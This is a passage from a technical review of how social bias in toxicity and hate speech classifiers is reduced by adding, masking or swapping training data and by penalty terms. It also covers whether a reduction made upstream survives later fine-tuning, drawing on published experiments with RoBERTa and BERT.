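The same formula gives about 770 sentences for "homosexual", 310 for "queer" and 130 for "muslim". For the nine over-represented terms whose frequencies Dixon and colleagues published, the estimates add up to about 4,900, close to the 4,620 texts they added. "Gay" accounts for about two thirds of the total.

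After the additions, the word "gay" by itself no longer helps to predict the label. It can still help in combination with other words, such as an insult, which is what a classifier should learn.

Dixon and colleagues added non-toxic examples separately for each band of comment length. If all the added examples were long, most short comments containing "gay" in the training data would still be toxic, and the classifier could learn that the word is harmless only in long texts. "I am a gay man" would then still get a high toxicity score.

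### Chosen and random additions

They compared three versions of the classifier: a baseline, one with the 4,620 chosen additions, and a control with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times, because results vary from run to run.

| Version | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on template phrases | AUC on ordinary comments |
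|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Random additions | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| Chosen additions | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The chosen additions made up less than 4% of the training data but reduced the false positive equality difference by 29%. Random additions didn't reduce it at all, so the improvement came from the choice of sentences. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

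The published equality differences are too large to describe a single model, because each of the 51 terms can add at most 1 to the sum. They are probably totals over the ten runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points in the baseline and about 10 points with the chosen additions. The additions reduced the bias, but much of it remained.

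The test phrases also came from templates, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bias fell in real comments. A classifier trained on encyclopedia articles might treat "gay" as harmless only in that style of writing, since the articles rarely contain arguments or people describing themselves. The improvement on phrases like "I am gay" suggests that what the classifier learned wasn't limited to that style.

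### Additions that raise false positives

The result depends on which examples one adds. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) balanced a collection of news comments by both toxicity and whether they mention a social group, with 50,000 comments in each of the four combinations. In their best model, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mention a group, and from 1% to 6% for the others. The ratio between these rates fell, but the gap grew from two percentage points to five. Half of the balanced training data was toxic, compared with about 8% of the original, so the model flagged more comments whether or not they mentioned a group. Dixon and colleagues avoided this by adding only harmless text.

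*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found a similar problem with texts that people had edited just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on these texts were more accurate on data from other sources, but they also flagged harmless uses of identity terms more often. One possible reason is that an editor can make a sexist sentence harmless by deleting the reference to women. The word "women" would then appear only in the sexist version, which strengthens the classifier's association between the word and sexism.

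### Gender swaps and a larger corpus

In their experiments on sexist tweets, Park and colleagues tested a third remedy besides debiased embeddings and gender swaps. They trained each network first on 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general and then on the 18,000 labelled for sexism. Networks trained only on the larger collection had shown little gender bias, with gaps in false positive rates of at most 4.5 percentage points. The table shows the results for the recurrent network.

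| Remedy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates | AUC on templates | AUC on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 points | 30.1 points | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| Debiased embeddings | 27.0 | 27.4 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| Gender swap | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| Debiased embeddings and swap | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| Larger corpus first | 18.1 | 24.1 | 0.761 | 0.874 |
| Larger corpus and swap | 9.5 | 14.1 | 0.768 | 0.862 |
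| All three | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

The larger corpus reduced errors on the templates more than the gender swap did, but left most of the false positive gap. Combining all three remedies worked best in the recurrent network with attention, where the gap fell from 30.6 to 3.0 points and AUC on the templates rose from 0.631 to 0.912.

Adding a copy of each tweet with the gendered words swapped can equalize errors without reducing them. Suppose that 60 of 100 tweets containing "woman" are sexist, compared with 20 of 100 containing "man". After the swapped copies are added, each word appears in 200 tweets, 80 of which are sexist, so the share is 40% for both. This weakens the association between "woman" and sexism in the training data but strengthens it for "man". Adding non-sexist tweets containing "woman" would lower the share for "woman" without raising it for "man".

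Every remedy slightly lowered AUC on ordinary tweets. But the test tweets came from the same skewed collection as the training tweets, so a network that treated "woman" as a sign of sexism would have gained accuracy from its bias. Some of the loss may therefore come from removing that bias.

### Deleting the identity terms

A simpler idea is to delete the words that mislead a classifier. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, using a BERT classifier for posts on Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They removed 25 terms, including "muslim" and "black", from the training and test texts. To measure false positives, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain these terms and assumed that none was hate speech.

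Deletion lowered the share of articles the classifier wrongly flagged from 22.2% to 10.2%, but it also lowered the share of hateful posts the classifier caught from 66.8% to 60.1%. After deletion, the classifier could no longer identify whether a sentence was about a social group, and whether a sentence is hate speech often depends on this.

Replacing every identity term on a list with the same placeholder can also lead a classifier to associate all of those groups with toxicity, even if the training data did so for only some of them. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, the placeholder by itself got a toxicity score of 0.54. "Christian" was not on the list, and the classifier gave "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.16, compared with 0.61 for the same sentence with "Muslim".

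### Proxies and word dropout

Deleting identity terms only from the training data may not help. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, masked them in the Wikipedia comments before fine-tuning BERT on those comments. On template phrases, the average false positive rate across terms was 7.3% without masking and 7.7% with it. For "gay" and "homosexual", the classifier trained without masking flagged practically every harmless phrase.

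Panda and colleagues attribute the false positives to proxies, words that often occur with an identity term. During pre-training, BERT learned to predict "gay" from words such as "lesbian" and "homophobia", and vice versa. If the classifier then learns that comments with these proxies are often toxic, it may associate "gay" with toxicity too, even though it never saw that word during fine-tuning.

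The false positive rates varied widely between identity terms, so the test phrases must still have contained those terms. Without them, phrases from the same template would have been identical, and the rates would have been equal. Deletion may have reduced false positives for Kennedy and colleagues because they also removed the terms from the test texts.

Panda and colleagues' solution was to mask the proxies too. They measured the association between a word $w$ and an identity term $a$ with

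$$\text{nPMI}(w, a) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(w, a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\ln p(w, a)},$$

where $p(w)$ and $p(a)$ are the shares of texts that contain each word and $p(w, a)$ is the share that contain both. The value is 1 if the words always occur together and 0 if they are independent. For example, if "gay" is in 0.5% of comments, another word is in 1% and both are in 0.25%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the value is 3.91/5.99, or 0.65. The method masks every word whose value for any identity term reaches a chosen threshold.

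This lowered the average false positive rate on the templates from 7.3% to 1.8% and slightly raised accuracy. For "gay", the rate fell from nearly 100% to 38% or 18% (the paper gives both figures). Masking 30% of all words at random didn't help, so it matters which words are masked. On real comments, the average false positive rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, while average accuracy across terms fell by about one percentage point.

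Word dropout needs no new text, but it removes information. The words associated with "gay" in this dataset include "sucks" and "die", which can also signal real abuse. Panda and colleagues warn that losing this information may matter more in tasks other than classification.

### Penalising the weight on identity terms

A classifier can also keep identity terms but learn to rely on them less. Kennedy and colleagues measured how much a term contributes to the hate score regardless of its context. They replaced the words around it with alternatives suggested by a language model, masked the term and recorded how far the score fell. The average fall over many contexts is the term's importance, $\phi(w)$.

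During training, they added a penalty for this importance to the ordinary loss $L_0$:

$$L = L_0 + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w)^2$$

The sum covers the identity terms in the text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the classifier from reacting to "black" in every context but still lets it react to "black" combined with a dehumanising word.

With $\alpha = 1$, the Gab classifier wrongly flagged 9.9% of the news articles, about as few as with deletion, but it still caught 69.4% of the hateful posts. Its F1 score was 66.7, compared with 67.9 originally and 63.4 with deletion. With $\alpha = 0.1$, F1 rose to 69.5, but the classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of the articles. F1 varied by a few points between runs, so the reduction in false positives is clearer than the differences in F1.

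A second classifier, trained on posts from a white supremacist forum, originally flagged 7.7% of articles wrongly. Deletion barely changed that share, but the penalty reduced it to 4.6%.

### Penalising score differences within pairs

Counterfactual logit pairing, the penalty that Garg and colleagues applied to matched pairs, works on the classifier's output. A logit is the score before the classifier converts it to a probability $p$, and equals $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If $g(x)$ is the logit for a text $x$ and $x'$ is a copy with its identity terms swapped at random, the loss for that text is

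$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,|g(x) - g(x')|.$$

The scores of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight" correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89, so the penalty is 7.78λ. The penalty is zero if both sentences get the same score, whatever that score is. The ordinary loss still pushes both scores down if the sentences are harmless. With $\lambda = 5$, both fell to 0.14.

Garg and colleagues compared this penalty with the placeholder and with ordinary counterfactual augmentation. In the table, the first two columns give the average score difference within pairs of harmless comments, and the last two give the average difference in error rates between identity terms.

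| | Pairs, listed terms | Pairs, unlisted terms | False positive rates | False negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

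AUC on ordinary comments was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. A strong penalty halved the differences in false positive rates but widened the differences in false negative rates. The weakest penalty slightly reduced both. None of the methods helped much with terms missing from the list.

Augmentation had a surprisingly small effect, and "Some people are gay" still scored 0.82. This may be because the copies were spread over 35 identity terms, so too few contained "gay" to outweigh the original toxic comments.

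In a tutorial, TensorFlow applies a similar penalty to pairs in which one text lacks the identity term, such as "I am a gay man" and "I am a man". Without the penalty, removing such terms changed the classifier's decision for 13% of comments about women and 14% of those about men. The penalty reduced both figures by about 90%. Most of the terms were words for men and women, and the analysis excluded transgender people because the data contained too few comments about them.

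### Moderation models built on language models

Developers of newer moderation systems also add examples to counter this bias. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI reported that early versions of its moderation model classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI filled templates with the names of groups to produce hateful examples, and with objects such as "black blanket" to produce harmless ones. The harmless examples show that "black" can be an ordinary word, but since they are not about people, they do not directly show that a statement about black women can be harmless. OpenAI also found that mixing in noisy synthetic data could make the model worse.

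Google used counterfactual augmentation for *ShieldGemma* (2024). A language model found identity terms in the training texts and replaced each with a random term from the same category. People then removed bad results, and each new text kept the original's label. This should make the model treat groups more alike, but unlike Dixon and colleagues' method, it doesn't increase the share of harmless examples.

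In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Perspective. All four had their largest group differences on comments about sexual orientation, and OpenAI's were the largest overall. The audit doesn't show how many harmless comments the services flagged, because neither of its two measures separates false positives from correct decisions. One measure, demographic parity, compares how often a service flags comments about each group, whether or not they are toxic. The other compares comments that portray groups in a similar way, for example negatively.

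In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) balanced training data for language models on a much larger scale. They asked eight models to write positive and negative remarks about 34 groups in the voices of 2,285 invented people, some based on posts from the forum 4chan. They then selected up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts per group, 67,452 in all. Fine-tuning on these texts raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 on four hate speech datasets from 70.7% to 78.4%. For groups where detection was weak, training on all the groups also worked better than training on one group at a time.

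In this dataset, as in Dixon and colleagues', the group mentioned no longer predicts the label. But half of the texts are hateful, compared with under 10% of the Wikipedia comments. A model trained on this dataset might flag too many comments on an ordinary website, as Reichert and colleagues' models did. F1 combines missed hate speech with false positives, so the higher score doesn't show that false positives fell.

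Errors in the labels are another concern. Six automatic judges voted on each text, and four votes were enough to label it hateful. When Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on posts with human labels, 26% of the posts it labeled hateful were not hateful according to the human labels. The rule did better on the texts they generated, where it agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% of the time. If the remaining errors are more common for some groups, equal numbers of examples for each group would not remove the bias.

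Balancing by group also does not address associations with topics such as politics, which Wang and colleagues found in language models. One harmless comment that GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged, "Yes you are," contains no identity term, so neither balancing nor masking listed terms would directly correct the error.

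## Whether a reduction in bias survives fine-tuning

Most developers who use a pre-trained model download it and fine-tune it on their own data. The argument for removing social bias before they download it is that fine-tuned models inherit bias from pre-trained ones, so removing it once would protect every later use.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that a reduction in bias that survives fine-tuning could save a lot of work. Reducing bias during fine-tuning may require an additional training objective, a fairness measure that suits the task, and labels for the dialect of each text or the group it mentions. Some methods also need demographic data about users. Webster and colleagues likewise hoped that developers could reduce bias once, in pre-training, and keep the benefit in many tasks.

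The first premise is hardly in doubt, and there is also evidence that fine-tuned models inherit bias. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in pre-trained models tend to remain after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data do not contain them. In computer vision, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) also found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, although the fine-tuning data can overwrite it.

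Debiasing a model before fine-tuning does not necessarily make the fine-tuned model less biased. The model may learn the same bias again from the fine-tuning data, in which case removing the bias inherited from pretraining changes little. Fine-tuning may also undo the debiasing.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model would also be essentially unbiased. They trained a small set of additional weights to reduce bias in the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, then added the same weights to the instruction-tuned versions. The StereoSet stereotype score, where 50 is balanced, fell from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves the bias in much the same place in the model. But they added the weights after fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test whether an earlier reduction would have survived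 it.

### A first stage with mitigation

Jin and colleagues tested survival directly, with RoBERTa and two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the model on one dataset with a method that reduces bias.
2. Keep the encoder, which turns a text into vectors, and discard the classifier head, the last layer, which turns the vectors into a decision.
3. Attach a new head and fine-tune the whole model on a second dataset, with no further attempt to reduce bias.

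In the first round, they used explanation regularization for identity terms, adversarial training for gender, and tried both for dialect. They did not use augmentation or debiased embeddings. Explanation regularization is Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on the importance of listed words. In adversarial training, a second classifier is trained to predict the group from the encoder's vectors. The encoder's loss is the task loss minus the second classifier's loss, so the encoder is trained to do the task well while making the group hard to predict.

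The simplest test split a corpus of labelled posts from the social network Gab in half and used one half for each round. The table shows the results on the second half. Lower false positive differences mean less bias between identity terms.

| Training | F1 | False positive difference, templates | False positive difference, Gab posts | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half only | 37.9 | 21.5 | 35.6 | 31.5% |
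| First round without mitigation | 42.4 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 24.7% |
| First round with mitigation | 43.8 | 10.0 | 34.3 | 18.6% |
| Second half only, with mitigation | 38.1 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 16.0% |

On the template sentences, part of the reduction clearly survived fine-tuning. An ordinary first round of training, without mitigation, lowered the difference from 21.5 to 17.7, probably because it gave the model twice as many examples to learn from. The 10.0 reached after a first round with mitigation should therefore be compared with 17.7. Mitigation during the final training worked much better than either kind of first round.

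The results for real Gab posts are less encouraging. Mitigating bias in the first round lowered the difference by only three points compared with an unmitigated first round, about as much as the results varied between runs. Direct mitigation roughly halved the difference. Jin and colleagues consider this measure less reliable because few posts mention identity terms, but it is the closest of the three measures to what a moderator of the site would see.

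### Other datasets, other tasks and several biases

A model debiased once has to work on data its developer never saw, so Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with different datasets in the two rounds. The datasets included posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and two separate collections of tweets labelled for abuse.

| First → second dataset | Measure of bias | No first round | Unmitigated first round | Mitigated first round | Direct mitigation |
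|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront → Gab | Template difference | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | Template difference | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Tweets → other tweets | African American English tweets flagged | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| Biographies → coreference | WinoBias gap | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 | not given |

The mitigated first round did better than the unmitigated one in every row, but in the two hate speech rows, most of the improvement over no first round came from the additional training rather than the mitigation. Upstream mitigation did better than direct mitigation only on the tweets, where direct mitigation slightly increased the share flagged. The percentages are calculated as if all of these tweets were harmless. The researchers checked a sample and found that 93% of the tweets in it clearly were harmless.

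Starting from the "debiased" model produced a more biased coreference system than starting from ordinary RoBERTa. Training on biographies before coreference widened the WinoBias gap from 8.04 to 10.54 points, and mitigation undid only about half of this increase.

Dialect bias also failed to improve in a test that should have been easier, where each round of fine-tuning used half of the same collection of tweets. The share of African American English tweets flagged was 26.4% without a first round and 28.9% after a first round with adversarial mitigation. It fell to about 23.5% when the first round also included hate speech data and explanation regularization for identity terms. Jin and colleagues call these results intriguing but don't explain them.

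Protecting every later use would mean reducing many biases in one model. When the first round combined Gab posts and tweets, the template difference on Stormfront fell to 8.4, compared with 11.0 without mitigation. When it combined Stormfront posts and tweets, the difference on Gab was 12.3, about the same as the 12.4 without mitigation. With adversarial training for the dialect, the difference on Gab rose to 21.3, slightly worse than with no first round. One version of a model mitigated for three biases at once had a WinoBias gap of 8.67. Another version reached 4.93, but only one of its six runs produced a usable coreference system.

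### Why a reduction can last

Jin and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients, which describe how a quantity changes when the model's weights change. Let $\phi$ be the importance of an identity term for the hate score and $\theta$ the weights of the encoder. For a small training step $\Delta\theta$,

$$|\Delta\phi| \approx |\nabla_\theta \phi \cdot \Delta\theta| \le |\nabla_\theta \phi|\,|\Delta\theta|.$$

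A step of length 0.01 can change the importance of identity terms by up to 0.05 if the gradient of that importance has length 5, but by at most 0.005 if the gradient has length 0.5. Mitigating bias in the first round lowered both the importance and the length of its gradient, and both stayed low throughout the second round. So the model relied little on identity terms when the second round began, and the first updates barely changed that.

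This describes what happened in the experiment but does not guarantee the same result on other data. The inequality applies to a single small step, and thousands of steps can move the weights to a point where the gradient is larger. This is likely if the identity term helps prediction on the new data.

Freezing the encoder, which should preserve the reduction in bias if later training weakens it, did not help overall. From Stormfront to Gab, freezing lowered the template difference from 12.2 to 7.8, but F1 also fell from 49.9 to 45.4. From Gab to Stormfront, the difference rose from 6.9 to 8.2 and the share of news articles wrongly flagged rose from 18.8% to 35.4%. The share of African American English tweets flagged rose from 18.8% to 35.2%. Penalizing changes to the encoder's weights did not help overall either. The researchers suspect that a frozen encoder can't adapt to the context that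 the new task requires, so the classifier relies on simple, misleading clues.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a more negative conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They call the premise that classifiers inherit bias from pre-trained models the bias transfer hypothesis. If it is right, changing the bias in a pre-trained model should change the bias in classifiers built from it.

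Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, they applied SentDebias to its word embeddings, added random noise to the embeddings, or replaced all the weights with random ones, which amounts to skipping pre-training. They then fine-tuned each version either to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, with the pronouns removed, or to detect toxic comments in the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues.

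For occupations, the upstream measure was a version of pronoun ranking. For toxicity, it was how negative the words were that the model predicted after phrases like "gay people are". The downstream measures were two ratios, for an occupation $y$ and an identity term $i$:

$$\frac{\Pr(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{she},\, Y = y)}{\Pr(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{he},\, Y = y)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Pr(\text{flagged} \mid i,\, \text{harmless})}{\Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

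A ratio of 1 means no bias. If a classifier flags 12% of harmless comments containing the word "gay" and 3% of all harmless comments, the second ratio is 4.

SentDebias lowered the upstream bias as intended, but the occupation classifier hardly changed. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". When Steed and colleagues multiplied the amount that SentDebias subtracts by 50, the downstream biases of the 28 occupations still had a correlation of 0.96 with the original ones. The biases also stayed roughly constant in size, which the correlation alone cannot show, since halving every bias would leave it at 1.

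With random weights, the correlation was 0.93. This model was trained only on the biographies used for fine-tuning, yet it made nearly the same distinctions between women and men. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce the bias.

The toxicity results were less uniform. Noise or random weights modestly reduced the median bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The version with random weights classified only 67.4% of the comments correctly. Labeling every comment harmless would have been more accurate, since roughly nine in ten comments in this collection are harmless. The results for this version are therefore little evidence of how a useful classifier would behave.

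### What the regressions found

The upstream and downstream scores of ordinary RoBERTa did correlate, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. But both could reflect a third factor. If most nurses on the web are women, then both the pre-training text and the biographies will contain that pattern. Steed and colleagues therefore fitted a regression for each task, which for occupations was

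$$\ln(\text{downstream ratio}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{upstream bias} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{share of women} + \dots$$

The remaining terms account for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model. The analysis of toxicity replaces the share of women with the share of comments containing the identity term that are toxic.

Across all the pre-trained versions, $\beta_2$ was 0.633 for occupations, so an occupation with 10 percentage points more women had a ratio about 6.5% higher ($e^{0.0633} \approx 1.065$). Upstream bias had almost no effect. Lowering it by 0.3, about as much as SentDebias did for nurses, was associated with a 0.5% change in the ratio. For toxicity, a share of toxic comments 10 percentage points higher was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive ratio, and a one-standard-deviation increase in negative sentiment was associated with a 3.7%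 higher one.

Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the downstream bias in both tasks. Their tables for ordinary RoBERTa support this conclusion better for the occupation task than for the toxicity task.

| | Upstream coefficient alone | Upstream coefficient with data bias included | Variation explained, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.043 | −0.068 | 3%, then 50% |
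| Toxicity | 0.569 | 0.568 | 7%, then 29% |

For occupations, the apparent effect of upstream bias disappears and changes sign once the regression includes the share of women. For toxicity, the coefficient on upstream bias stays the same when the regression includes the toxic share of the comments, so that share can't explain the link. Pre-training and fine-tuning data seem to contribute separately to bias in the toxicity task. The estimates are rougher than one would expect from the number of data points, because the same identity term appears up to seven times, once for each test sentence.

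### Changing the fine-tuning data instead

If the bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data, balancing that data should reduce it. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men. The biases after fine-tuning correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so balancing did very little for pre-trained RoBERTa.

For toxicity, they removed comments that mention identity terms. The table shows how strongly each version's biases correlate with the ordinary classifier's across the identity terms.

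| | Comments with identity terms kept | All of them removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern of bias disappeared only when the model had neither pre-training nor comments with identity terms. Either source alone could produce much of it. Upstream changes can therefore have little effect even if pre-trained models do pass on bias, because the fine-tuning data restore the bias that debiasing removed. This also explains why deleting data fails in a pre-trained model. RoBERTa classified a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that it had learned from the web how often people use the word as an insult.

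Deleting comments removes evidence for the association but adds none against it. Dixon and colleagues' method of adding harmless comments does provide evidence against it. Their method might therefore work better in a pre-trained model, but Steed and colleagues did not test it.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT. They too found that upstream changes had little effect on either task and that balancing the biographies did not help. But deleting more words from the biographies reduced the bias for every occupation in the pre-trained model. To choose the words, they searched BERT's embeddings for those closest to "he" and "she", checked by hand that these were related to gender, and removed the top 75.

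They also selected words by their position along a gender direction in word2vec, as in hard debiasing, and got similar results. The average position of the words in a biography identified the person's gender with 96% accuracy. The direction was useful for finding words to remove from the training text, even though subtracting such a direction from the model does little to reduce bias in a fine-tuned classifier.

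According to the paper's abstract, even slight changes in how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data significantly affect a pre-trained model. According to its introduction, such changes sometimes help, but only without pre-training. The experiments support the narrower claim that removing words that indicate gender worked, while balancing the counts of women and men did not.

### Augmentation during pre-training

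Subtracting a direction from finished embeddings is a small, late intervention. Webster and colleagues instead pre-trained BERT and ALBERT from scratch on text that included swapped copies. This augmentation improved BERT's results for coreference and sentence similarity but not for biographies.

The coreference result can't show whether the improvement survives fine-tuning, because the encoder stayed frozen and only a small classifier on top of it was trained on the task. The other two tests involved fine-tuning. Both BERT and ALBERT improved on the similarity test. For ALBERT, the correlation between its scores and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.64 to 0.20. BERT's improvement was larger but varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.21 over five runs. Neither model improved on the biographies test.

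Webster and colleagues measured bias repeatedly while BERT learned the similarity task. The gendered correlation rose with accuracy, so fine-tuning restored some of the bias, but the correlation stayed lower in the augmented model than in the original, even when some layers were frozen. The augmented model also stayed as accurate as the original with up to 23 of its 24 layers frozen.

Stronger dropout also gave some protection. After 100,000 more steps of pre-training with it, BERT's correlation on the similarity task fell from 0.56 to 0.43. But accuracy on that task became unstable, and the biography result again did not change.

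The difference between the two tasks is probably due to their data. In the biographies, women make up most of some occupations and few of others, so gender helps predict the label, which would lead training to restore the bias. Connecting women with nursing is much less useful for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The similarity test also uses the words "man" and "woman", which were on the swap list.

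In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested data augmentation, dropout and Kaneko and Bollegala's fine-tuning method on seven models of the BERT family. They debiased each model by briefly training it further on news commentary. The models relearned social biases when fine-tuned for a task, and bias scores from before and after fine-tuning were only weakly correlated.

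Kaneko and colleagues distinguish two sources of this relearned bias. One is the wording of the fine-tuning texts, for example if most sentences about nurses refer to them as women. The other is the labels. If raters judge "A nurse is cooking" to be closer in meaning to "A woman is cooking" than to "A man is cooking", a model that predicts the ratings well has to reproduce their bias. Swapping words in the pretraining data can't correct such labels.

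*Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) varied how biased the fine-tuning data were. In most cases, the fine-tuned model was more biased than the debiased model it started from. The paper argues that the debiased model's bias is a lower limit on the fine-tuned model's bias as long as the task data contain any bias.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also lower one bias score while raising another. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, without any debiasing, the effect size on one association test fell from 0.542 to −0.033, while the effect size on a test of religious bias rose from 0.035 to 1.200. A low score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of the score afterwards. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) found that no method of reducing intrinsic gender bias, when used alone, consistently changed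 the bias of text classifiers.

### Bias that returns with a new classifier

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) examined the opposite direction in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They reduced bias during fine-tuning by changing the task's training data, then looked at how the encoder's internal representations had changed.

They measured how easily a classifier could extract gender from the encoder's vectors. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, half of them women. Recording everyone's gender takes 1,000 bits. If the classifier's predictions from the vectors reduce this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. Higher compression means gender is easier to extract.

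Next, they froze the encoder, discarded the head and trained a new one on the original data. For occupations, the table gives the correlation between the gap in true positive rates and the share of women in each occupation. For coreference, it gives the WinoBias gap in F1 points.

| Task and fine-tuning data | Compression | Bias with first head | Bias with new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, original data | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
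| Occupations, balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupations, balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Occupations, names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Coreference, original data | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Coreference, names removed | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Coreference, augmentation | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Coreference, names removed and augmentation | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

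Most of the occupation classifier's bias returned with the new head, although removing biographies to balance the data had looked like the best remedy. The encoder still contained nearly as much gender information as before, and the first head had merely learned not to use it. In a further test, the researchers trained only a head on the balanced data, without fine-tuning the encoder. The correlation was 0.15, so a head can greatly reduce measured bias by itself.

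The reduction in bias from augmentation lasted better. Some of the coreference gap returned, but the gap stayed well below its level without augmentation, and compression was also lower. Across the coreference models, compression explained 82% of the variation in the WinoBias gap, compared with 25% for a contextual version of WEAT. For the occupation measure in the table, compression explained only 5% with the original heads and 30% with the new ones.

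Orgad and colleagues warn about reusing debiased encoders in the way Jin and colleagues propose. That procedure discards the head, so any reduction in bias that existed only in the head is lost. Some of the effect of explanation regularization survived, so it must have changed the encoder as well.

Orgad's and Steed's results on balancing seem to conflict. Both groups balanced the same dataset by removing biographies before fine-tuning RoBERTa, but only Orgad and colleagues saw a large effect. One likely reason is that Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns. When pronouns are present and most nurses are women, "she" is a direct clue to the occupation, and balancing makes it uninformative. Without pronouns, the remaining bias may come from differences in how people describe women and men in the same job, which balancing doesn't change. The two groups also used different measures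 of bias.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between Jin's and Steed's results comes from what they removed. SentDebias subtracts a direction but does not train the model to do any task without it. Gender is still useful when the model is fine-tuned on biographies, and the model can recover it from other words and in later layers. In Jin's first round, the encoder instead learns to detect hate speech while relying less on identity terms. The next hate speech dataset requires the same skill, so fine-tuning on it is less likely to undo this change. The coreference failure fits this account, since predicting occupations gives the model little practice at linking pronouns to people.

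The results also depend on the test. Jin's clearest gains were on template sentences, while mitigating bias in the first round made little difference on Gab and Stormfront posts. Steed and colleagues found something similar on real comments and biographies. No experiment has compared subtracting a direction, mitigating bias in the first round and augmenting the pre-training data on the same model with the same tests, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It also applies only to models whose weights change in fine-tuning, which excludes the prompted models in *Bias after Prompting*.

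Recent work on BERT models has moved towards reducing bias during fine-tuning. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) take this approach because, they argue, ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies bias and debiasing during pre-training is too expensive for large models. Their fine-tuning objective is designed to remain effective when the mix of data changes unfavourably, and they report significant reductions in bias with little loss of performance.

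A developer could also mitigate bias in both rounds of training. When Jin and colleagues added explanation regularization to the second round, mitigating a first round on Stormfront lowered the template difference on Gab from 4.2 to 3.4, but mitigating a first round on Gab raised the difference on Stormfront from 3.8 to 4.5. These changes are small compared with what direct mitigation achieved alone, so upstream mitigation is mainly useful to developers who lack the labels or word lists to correct the final training. They still need to test the finished classifier, because the coreference system in Jin's experiment became more biased despite upstream mitigation.

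## Whether bias persists through instruction tuning and prompting

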